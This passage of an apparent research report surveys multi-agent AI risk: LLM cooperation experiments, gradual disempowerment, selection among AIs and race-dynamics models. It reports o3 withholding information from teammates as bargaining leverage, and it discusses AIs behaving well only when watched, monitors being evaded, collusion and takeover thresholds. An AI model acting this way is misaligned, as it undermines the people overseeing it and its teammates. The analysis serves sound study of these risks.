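Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules that told them to move left. Although each model drove correctly by its own rules, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with only 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

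They define conflict much more broadly than fighting, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. The restaurant evening and most wars are examples.

Collusion, as among the pricing agents, is cooperation that people don't want.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because those failures come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents are better at achieving. Whether capability brings cooperation may therefore depend on the type of failure.

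### Whether more capable models share better

Researchers have tested this with shared resources and with public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contribute. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim, in which agents do tasks such as fishing from a shared lake. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that each group contains five agents running on the same model. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and the simulation lasts at most 12 rounds. In each round, the agents choose how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to 100. If the stock falls below 5, it collapses.

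If each agent takes 10 units a round, half the fish remain and the lake refills, so each agent can catch 120 units over the 12 rounds. If each takes 20, the lake is empty after one round. Even a single greedy agent does badly. If it takes 20 a round while the others take 10, the stock falls to 80 and then to 40, which is less than the agents try to take in round three. The greedy agent catches at most 60 units, half of what it could have caught by taking 10 a round like the others.

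Overfishing at the start is therefore usually a failure to think ahead, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most GovSim failures to this. Capability helped, since only the largest models ever kept the resource going, but even the best had a survival rate below 54 percent. Letting the agents talk to each other helped a great deal. It also helped to add a sentence telling each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount.

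Newer models still have trouble when they can't talk to each other. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of one model played electricity users who had power to spare by day and needed more at night. They could draw on a shared reserve that renewed itself, and each was told to keep its own supply running. All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew fast enough to meet demand.

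When demand was 20 percent higher than the reserve could sustain, the agents could have cut their use, but they drew the reserve down. In early rounds, they requested on average 1.21 times the most the reserve could renew in a round. The researchers calculated that even selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they valued service in each round 95 percent as much as service in the round before. The models were therefore hurting themselves, much like the overfishing agents in GovSim. But most of them were small, cheap models, and the experiment did not test whether stronger ones would do better.

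Agents may also reject a rule that would save some of them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write laws as short programs and vote on them. When there were too few fish for everyone, they readily drafted laws to expel members but almost never passed them, even when this would have saved the rest of the group. The agents failed to manage the fishery, but many people would be uneasy about AIs that did pass such laws.

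The evidence on capability from public-goods games is more worrying. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round. Agents could put tokens into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pot, an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it put in. A selfish agent would therefore contribute nothing, even though everyone would be better off if everyone contributed.

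Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, older models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, contributed 18.7 and 13.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier version of the game. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed only 9.2 and 5.4. Agents could also pay to punish each other. With its reasoning set to high, o3-mini contributed more than it did on the low setting but earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

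By 2026, the split between reasoning models and others had mostly disappeared, because both kinds free-rode. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games that reward selfishness, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points. In one-off games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time. Only the much older GPT-4o often cooperated.

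Then the researchers changed the rules. The models met repeatedly in some games, or could see how their partners had treated others. In other games they could let a mediator whose plan everyone knew choose for them, or sign contracts to pay each other based on their actions. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If a contract makes each defector pay the other player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and its partner with 2. Cooperating is then best whatever the other player does.

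The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column is for a simulated population in which high-scoring models gradually replaced low-scoring ones.

| Rule | Mixed group of models | After better scorers spread |
|---|---|---|
| Play once, no help | 7% | 2% |
| See a partner's record | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
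| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

GPT-4o was the most generous model without mediators and contracts, but it earned the least with them. More capable models were less generous when they had nothing to gain, but better at using rules that rewarded cooperation.

In a final experiment, reported in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model had to complete tasks that required information held by other copies. The agents lost nothing by sharing it and were all told to maximise the group's revenue, so they had no temptation to withhold it. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent of what perfect teamwork would have achieved and o3-mini 50 percent, but the more capable o3 completed only 17 percent.

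o3 could do the work, since it reached 95 percent when software answered all its requests automatically. But it stayed at 15 percent when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. In its private notes, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with. Its output nearly tripled when it received a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information it shared. Yadav and colleagues found no relationship between general capability and teamwork, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

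All these experiments came out before Claude Fable 5.2, so they say little about the strongest models available now, let alone a superintelligence.

### What the experiments mean for Yudkowsky's prediction

Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to solve coordination problems among themselves. Trivedi and colleagues deny that capability brings cooperation. They argue that if it did, failures in games with several players should become rarer as models improve, but that more capable agents instead exploit each other more aggressively.

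The experiments don't fully support either view. Better planning should help when agents are ruining a resource they will need later, as it did in GovSim, but reasoning alone seems to make things worse when each agent gains by free-riding. Once models could bind themselves with contracts, though, the more capable ones mostly cooperated. This result favours Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligences to read each other's code or build a successor that both trust, rather than rely on goodwill. Either method would serve the same purpose as a contract.

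But the experimenters enforced the contracts and explained exactly how they worked. Nobody has shown that AIs could set up reliable enforcement by themselves. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that a capable AI will search for gaps in any rule it has to follow, so someone has to keep revising the rules.

Groups of copies are one test of Yudkowsky's view. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same decision. An agent in GovSim that reasoned this way would take only 10 fish. The models needed the extra sentence about what would happen if everyone took more to prompt a similar thought. This is mild evidence against expecting today's models to cooperate in this way, though an agent can use the argument only if it knows that it is dealing with copies.

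Trivedi and colleagues argue against the view that a superintelligence could avoid all these problems by predicting how everyone would respond to it. They say that its release would create situations with no precedent, that people would react to its predictions, and that it would have to model other agents who were modelling it. They compare this to finance, where decades of better models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, because traders act on the forecasts and so change the market.

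This is a good reply if the AI has to keep dealing with other agents indefinitely. It is a much weaker reply to the worry about a takeover, because an AI that disabled its opponents would no longer have to predict them and would be back to a single-agent problem. Trivedi and colleagues themselves note that AI developers can make changes in days that take an organisation months, so an attack might be over before most people had adapted to it.

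They also argue that open societies would not accept an AI's control as legitimate, however good its predictions were. But a misaligned AI would need acceptance only from people who could still stop it.

### Living with disagreement

Trivedi and colleagues' interest in rules and institutions draws on an earlier essay by some of the same researchers. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) object to the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on what is right. They see this idea in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more and thought faster.

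Leibo and colleagues expect that people will always disagree. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing together a large quilt of many colours. Christians and Buddhists disagree about whether people have souls, but they can share a city because they have courts, traffic laws and habits of compromise. Leibo and colleagues would let different communities shape the AIs they use and divide authority over AI among many overlapping bodies, from users to regulators.

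This is a reasonable criticism of a plan to give one AI a single set of values and put it in charge. It weakens the doom argument much less, because that argument doesn't assume that minds converge on the same values. Yudkowsky fears that AIs will end up with values very unlike ours, and he wrote in *AGI Ruin* that extrapolated volition was too complex to attempt with the first powerful AI. Permanent disagreement among people would make it harder to say what an aligned AI should do, but it wouldn't make a misaligned one less dangerous.

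Leibo and colleagues treat concerns about AIs that seek power as part of a wider worry about any person, company or alliance becoming too powerful, and they say this doesn't reduce those concerns. They want institutions strong enough to stop any one party from dominating the rest. Courts and regulators can do that only while they have more power than the parties they restrain, so these institutions would have to be in place before any AI, or coalition of AIs, had a decisive strategic advantage.

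### Whether a collective failure could be catastrophic

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of these experimental results and still defend their conclusion. The failure of today's AIs to share a lake doesn't show that a misaligned superhuman AI would be harmless. The title of Trivedi and colleagues' paper predicts a superintelligence that is unlikely to cooperate, which should not reassure the people living alongside it. Misaligned AIs that failed to cooperate with each other would be less likely to unite against humans, but a war between them could still kill people.

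It is harder to say whether AIs that each do their job could cause a catastrophe without any of them being misaligned. Most known failures of this kind have been limited. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent within the day. Prices began to recover after an exchange's safeguard paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. The damage was small because the safeguard was already in place and there was time to let markets settle.

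Military systems might not allow such a pause. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even when the game began calmly and peaceful options were available. If two governments each relied on an AI that correctly judged hesitation to be dangerous, both could follow good advice and still end up in a nuclear war that killed millions of people, even if neither AI was trying to harm anyone.

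Human extinction would be much less likely to happen this way. Accidents tend to stop on their own. A financial panic ends once everyone who wants to sell has sold, and a war damages the power stations and factories that the AIs fighting it depend on. A misaligned superintelligence, however, could repair its losses and go after the survivors. A collective failure would be more likely to cause extinction if it kept benefiting the AIs or their owners after it began to harm people, as competition for land and energy might.

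## How competition could weaken human control without a takeover

Competition can keep harming people as long as each competitor gains from it, even if nobody wants the overall result. Some researchers therefore accept the critics' picture of a world with many AIs, firms and governments, but argue that people could still lose control of it. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many competitive steps, without any single seizure of power, so it doesn't require an AI to escape from a laboratory, plot with other AIs or win a war.

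If these researchers are right, critics need to do more than show that rivals would stop an AI like Sable, because the rivalry itself would be dangerous and more rivals could increase the danger.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story that begins with software for managers. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and it replaces some chief executives. Companies that automate less fall behind, so they copy their more automated competitors.

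The most automated companies make deals faster than the rest and trade more and more with one another. Some supply materials, some generate power, and some have robots that can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can keep running without anything from outside companies. One company adapts the management software to do engineering, including work on the software itself. Within a few years, machines have replaced most of the human staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

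At first, people get plenty of cheap goods. But banks are too slow for the companies, so they start using digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace the money. Competition law doesn't help much either, because it is meant to prevent harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies keep expanding until they have used up or destroyed the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need.

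Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Governments then find they can't shut the companies down without a civil war.

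He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. One person may wander off and the lead may change, but the group still gets there. If competition works like this, aligning or shutting down one AI or one company may not change where the world ends up. Changing the rules for everyone might even be easier.

The different versions show that the ending doesn't depend on who automates first. But governments fail to keep up in every version, so they don't establish that this ending is likely.

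Paul Christiano asked Critch why any company would try to maximise production if its AIs were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that such a company would also automate and trade quickly, but would spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, its AIs would work hard to secure more. He suspected that the AIs in the story were simply misaligned, which would make the story a version of the usual alignment problem rather than an alternative to it.

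Critch answered with the example of a board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check that the AI is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board wishes all the others would slow down too, but they can't agree to do so. The company therefore drifts away from what its owners want even though the AI obeys its instructions.

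Competition could lead people to lose control through a series of individually sensible decisions. It is a less convincing explanation for extinction, because a company board that had stopped meeting could still forbid its AI to destroy the food supply. Critch also warned that nearly perfect alignment may not be enough if small errors multiply. If each decision preserved 99.99 percent of what people value, ten thousand successive decisions would preserve about 37 percent, and a million would preserve almost nothing. But errors multiply like this only if they all push in the same direction and nobody corrects them.

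### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives a reason why the errors might push in the same direction. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AIs will evolve and that the ones that spread will tend to be bad for people.

Natural selection doesn't require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for it:

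- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AIs seem to meet all three conditions. They have different designs and instructions, developers base new models on old ones, and customers adopt some models and drop others. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

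In the future he describes, most companies tell their AIs not to break the law, but a less scrupulous company tells its AI only not to get caught breaking it. That AI has more options, so it usually makes more money, and other companies copy it. People check the AIs' work carefully at first, but stop after months without a mistake because checking costs money. When companies switch AIs off, they start with the ones they can easily do without, so the AIs that have become essential to daily work survive.

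Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others. They need not intend harm, just as a cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest doesn't wish that bird ill.

The three conditions guarantee that some traits will spread, but they don't determine which traits or how quickly. Hendrycks accepts that the remaining question is how strong the selection pressure will be. He expects it to be strong if AIs change quickly, differ a lot and face intense competition. A few companies now train the leading models, and huge numbers of copies share the same weights. This leaves less variation for selection to act on than there would be among thousands of independent AIs, although this similarity could also make it easier for AIs to collude.

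Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could inspect. Developers now build models that learn for themselves because they work better, even though engineers understand them much less well. Developers did give up a useful safety property, but this isn't evidence that selfishness is spreading. A modern chatbot is also much better than Deep Blue at doing what people ask.

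Hendrycks contrasts his view with the usual account of a single misaligned AI:

| Single-AI account | Hendrycks's account |
|---|---|
| Only the AI in the leading laboratory matters | Many AIs act in the world at once |
| AIs intend to disempower people | AIs can behave selfishly with or without intending to |
| A fanatical optimiser destroys us | Evolutionary forces wear us down |
| Any misalignment leads to doom | Some misalignment is inevitable |
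| Aligning an AI with a person is enough | Interactions among AIs, and malicious agents, matter too |

The table's left-hand column is unfair to Yudkowsky, who has long expected rival AIs, but the table does show how much Hendrycks concedes to the critics. He thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly among AIs without that obsession. Competition could therefore protect people from an AI fixated on a single goal and still favour AIs that put their own growth first.

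### Developers as breeders

In *The selfish machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI development is more like domestication than natural selection, because developers choose which AIs to copy. Farmers made wild cattle docile partly by breeding from the calmer animals. Developers can likewise retrain or withdraw a model that lies. Customers will avoid a model that deletes their files, and competition will favour obedient AIs if buyers want them.

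Most customers don't want an AI that ignores them, which is a serious problem for Hendrycks's argument. His best answer is that people can select only for what they can see. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let the cars pollute more on the road. The American government wanted clean cars but rewarded any car that passed its tests. An AI could pass its tests in the same way if it behaved well only when it detected signs that someone was watching. Customers also choose some products that are bad for them. TikTok's success, for example, led its rivals to push addictive short videos too.

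Domestication also works only while people control the breeding. Developers still decide which models to train and release, but Hendrycks warns that people would have less influence over future AIs if AIs took over designing their successors.

### The point at which misaligned AIs take over

One of Mohseni's models, mentioned earlier in connection with AI police, can help to settle whether breeding or selection wins. If aligned AIs leave humans a share *x* of their resources, and monitors catch each misaligned AI with probability *q* and take a fraction *σ* of what it has, misaligned AIs spread if

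*σ* × *q* < *x*.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty for being misaligned, and the right-hand side is what an AI loses by caring for humans. A developer who retires a misaligned AI also penalises it, so the mathematical model already allows for domestication. The outcome depends on whether developers and others catch enough misaligned AIs and penalise them heavily enough.

As before, detection weakens if the monitors belong to the population they watch. The chance of detection is *q*₀ when every monitor is honest, and falls to *q*₀(1 − *z*) when a share *z* of the population is misaligned. Suppose that aligned AIs leave humans 10 percent of their resources, a misaligned AI loses half of what it has if caught, and *q*₀ is 40 percent.

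| Misaligned share of AIs | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Cost of caring for humans | Which AIs grow faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40% | 20% | 10% | Aligned |
| 25% | 30% | 15% | 10% | Aligned |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| 75% | 10% | 5% | 10% | Misaligned |

The tipping point is

1 − *x* / (*σ* × *q*₀) = 1 − 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5.

Misaligned AIs die out if they make up fewer than half of the AIs, but they take over if they make up more than half, even though each honest monitor works as well as before.

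The tipping point can change a lot. If misaligned AIs get better at hiding and honest monitors catch only 25 percent of them, it falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. If monitors catch less than 20 percent, even a few misaligned AIs can spread through an otherwise aligned population. Greater generosity towards humans is also risky, because the tipping point would fall from 50 percent to 25 percent if aligned AIs left people 15 percent of their resources instead of 10 percent.

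Mohseni also simulates a path along which AI becomes steadily more capable and less dependent on people. If the mix of AIs stays the same, people become worse off than before AI about 75 percent of the way along the path. If less aligned AIs can spread, this happens at 68 percent when selection is slow and at 29 percent when it is fast. The path is illustrative and doesn't correspond to any number of years, but selection consistently makes things worse for people.

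These results assume that AIs spread by keeping resources for themselves. Today's AIs generally own nothing and spread because people pay to use them. So the model describes a later stage, when AIs control large amounts of resources and can decide how much to reinvest. Until then, customers and developers have far more influence over which AIs spread than they do in the model.

### Whether aligned AIs could keep up

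Even at that later stage, aligned AIs might not have to fall behind misaligned ones. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) considers the idea that people with aligned AIs can copy whatever works for misaligned ones. The name comes from game theory. In some games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

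Applied to AI, the assumption is that for any plan a misaligned AI has for gaining influence, people with equally capable aligned AIs and similar resources have a plan that works about as well. People can decide later how to use the influence they gain. If people and their AIs start with 99 percent of the world's resources, they should therefore end up with about 99 percent.

An aligned AI wouldn't have to give its owners much every year. It could keep them safe and comfortable, reinvest the rest and let them decide how to spend it later. To see how much even that would slow it down, suppose that misaligned AIs start with 1 percent of all resources and double them every year, while aligned AIs start with 99 percent and grow in proportion to what they reinvest.

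| Share that aligned AIs spend on people | Years until misaligned AIs catch up |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 917 |
| 10% | About 90 |
| 50% | About 16 |

If resources doubled every month instead of every year, the years in this example would become months, but no economy could double that many times. After about 44 doublings, the world's energy use would equal the Sun's whole output. If aligned AIs spent 10 percent of their resources on people, misaligned AIs would still have only about 9 percent of all resources after 44 years in the example. Spending a modest share of resources on people might therefore do aligned AIs little harm before all nearby resources were claimed.

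Christiano similarly argued to Critch that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. Critch agreed that the loss would be tiny in the long run but thought that ignoring people could be a big advantage early on. I find Critch more convincing about the early stage. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP, so keeping people at today's living standards would be expensive until the AI economy is much larger than today's economy. A company also loses time when managers must approve every important decision, and the delay may cost it more than their salaries.

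Wei Dai, another participant in the debate over Christiano's assumption, pointed out that people make mistakes, so an aligned AI that respects its owner's bad decisions will do worse than a misaligned AI that has no owner. Christiano worried that people would hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed wise at the time. People are also easier to kill than machines, so a misaligned AI could threaten the owners of aligned AIs with a pandemic, and the aligned AIs couldn't make an equivalent threat in return.

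Aligned AIs might also leave helping people to one another. Mohseni considers several AIs that all care about people, but not equally. If one AI helps people, the others get what they want without using their own resources. In equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The most caring AIs therefore grow most slowly. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to what people need to be as well off as they were before AI, or less. A tax on every AI would remove the advantage of caring less, but someone would have to be strong enough to collect it.

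If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, it also means that shares which are already very unequal would stay that way. People who own a lot of AI or other property could be protected, but people who have only their labour would have little for an AI to invest.

### States and economies that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from this dependence on labour. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on human labour.

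Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas help provide it because they are paid, and the customer can buy it because he or she also does useful work. Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. If AI did the work instead, most of that money would go elsewhere.

People might still live well on dividends or state payments, but they would have less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get even food, land and energy because AIs could outbid them or use these resources more productively.

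States depend on people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens can more easily ignore them, and taxes on AI companies might put many more governments in that position. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits even a dictator. An AI security force might never refuse, and it might be able to predict protests and stop them before they grow.

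Culture has also had a natural limit, because an idea dies out if it destroys everyone who believes it. That limit weakens if AIs can also create ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues point to Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, what they wrote became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

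They also argue that fixing one system can weaken people's control over another. If governments supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, the state would gain power over those people just when it no longer needed their taxes. Protecting people from manipulative AI would also give governments more control over what people could read.

Norway is a counterexample. It has earned large oil revenues since the 1970s and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. So a state can keep serving its citizens even when it doesn't need all of their taxes. But Norway still relies on human soldiers, judges and officials, and AI might eventually replace them too.

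If AIs stayed obedient, whoever controlled them would gain the power that most people lost. Mohseni considers a case where 5 percent of the population controls something AI needs, such as the supply of chips. Even if the AI doesn't care about these people at all, they stay better off than before AI until it can keep 92 percent of its productivity without human support. To stay better off, everyone else already needs the AI to care a good deal about people when it can keep only half. Most of this gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. This assumption seems realistic, since ordinary workers would undercut one another.

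Christiano could therefore be right, and so could Kulveit and colleagues. The owners of aligned AIs could keep their share of resources while most other people lost their influence over the world.

### Whether people would react in time

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like these describe a society sliding towards disaster without any real opposition. In his view, they include the feedback that makes things worse but omit what slows the decline. People might organise against AI, ban some uses of it or refuse to deal with companies that rely on it.

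They might do this before AI had changed very much, because people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of extremely powerful AI could cause a similar upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. AI's development might then stop, reverse or take different paths in different countries.

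Jedlička is right that a forecast of slow decline should explain why people put up with it. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, mainly to argue that it might fail. The companies with the most to gain from AI would also have the most money for lobbying and for shaping public opinion. They compare this to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing politicians and the public. That example also supports Jedlička, because many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, and smoking fell. But this took a long time, and AI, unlike cigarettes, could get better at persuading people every year.

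In the past, people could often resist because others needed them. Workers won shorter hours partly by going on strike, but a strike is no threat to a company that can run without its workers. Voters can still pass laws, but those laws only work if officials and police enforce them. Opposition to AI is therefore likely to work best while AI still depends on people, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

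A gradual loss of control gives people more than one chance, unlike the sudden attack that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. People can see some of the damage, change the law and try again. But each step may seem worthwhile at the time, and there may be no obvious moment to stop. The conflict that Jedlička expects would not necessarily leave people in control either, since they could lose the fight or wreck their own institutions during it.

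### How much companies have handed over

Better measurements could make the loss of control easier to see. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AIs, and how much money AIs spend without supervision.

The closest figures from 2026, discussed earlier, cover how much of the work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic is still steered by people. Both companies have handed a lot of work to AI, but AI developers probably trust their own products sooner than most other companies would.

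Neither figure is evidence that competition made a company give up control it wanted to keep. A better test would compare similar companies that kept human review with ones that dropped it. Critch's story would look more plausible if the companies that dropped review took customers from the others, and the others then dropped it too. It would look less plausible if unreviewed AIs made such expensive mistakes that companies brought back human reviewers.

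## Why AI developers and states race, and when they hold back

AI developers compete with one another at least as hard as the companies that buy their products do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to find ways to control the pace of AI development for everyone.

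In a race dynamic, each developer or state cuts back on safety or moves faster because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares need something like this in their account, because otherwise it is hard to see why anyone would build a machine that might kill its makers. Race dynamics are also a problem for critics who expect rivals to keep a dangerous AI in check, because the same rivalry could push people to build one.

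### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's safety level matters. Dropping all precautions raises a team's *c* − *s* by at most 1, so skill decides most races when *µ* is large, and recklessness decides most when *µ* is small.

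A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, and both know this. If A takes every precaution, B can overtake it by lowering its own safety below 0.7, and B prefers even a small chance of success to letting A win. A therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.3, where B could overtake it only with a safety level below zero. At that level, A wins the race with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

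The leader's safety in this setting is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, A could keep its safety at 0.6. B would get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting A win, and less than 0.3 by overtaking A.

If each team knows only its own capability, then with two teams and the same values of *e* and *µ*, each sets its safety at half its capability, so a weaker team takes more risk. In the last setting, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by 0.01 then raises a team's chance of winning by about 0.005. But the team already wins half the time, and each of those wins is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, which cancels the 0.005 gain. Both teams therefore take every precaution.

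The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

So learning more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners that it would not have if no team knew any capabilities. With low enmity and a small *µ*, the order of the last two columns can change, so that it is safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own.

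More competitors also usually increase the danger. One exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and *µ* is large, because then only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that, in a game where people had to choose between safe and unsafe development, those who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

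Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and encouraging groups to merge. They are less sure about secrecy, which might lower the risk in their model but would make agreements harder to reach.

### When it helps to know what a rival is doing

Each team in that model chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and reaches the opposite conclusion about information.

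In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the firms can improve their AI faster than that. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, safety research advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far AI gets ahead. If that risk is more than about 10 percent a year, both firms do better by keeping pace than by racing forever.

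Each firm might still be tempted to speed up alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, much as in the assurance game. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would rather pause even if its rival keeps racing.

They then suppose that firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. This lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. For example, suppose two careful firms each earn 3 a month. If one secretly speeds up, it earns 5 a month until the other notices, and from then on both race and earn 1 a month. If the firms value each month's earnings at 90 percent of the same earnings a month earlier, speeding up is worth more than restraint only if the rival takes at least seven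 months to notice.

Real developers can change their plans every month, so this model fits them better than the older one for most of a race. The older model may fit the end better, because a firm that expects to win before its rival can react has no reason to fear retaliation, and news that the rival is close could well make the firm careless.

Holding back also requires good monitoring. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't see clearly whether their rivals have stopped, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will give up first.

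### Whether anyone would race towards a disaster they expected

Critics can object that no developer or government would race to build superintelligence if they believed the doom argument, because they would expect winning to destroy them. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), where they reject the usual view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing increases several risks, that states may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that when one state races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

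The objection is right about people who share the same fears. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, each developer gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose that if either or both rush, there is also a probability *d* of a disaster, in which case each gets −10 instead. A developer that rushes alone can then expect 5(1 − *d*) − 10*d* = 5 − 15*d*. If *d* is above about 13 percent, this is less than the 3 it would get by waiting along with the other developer, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

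In the assurance game, developers cooperate more easily when both fear the risk more. If both put the risk at 15 percent, each needs to be about 77 percent sure that the other will wait before it waits too. If both put it at 30 percent, each needs to be only 22 percent sure.

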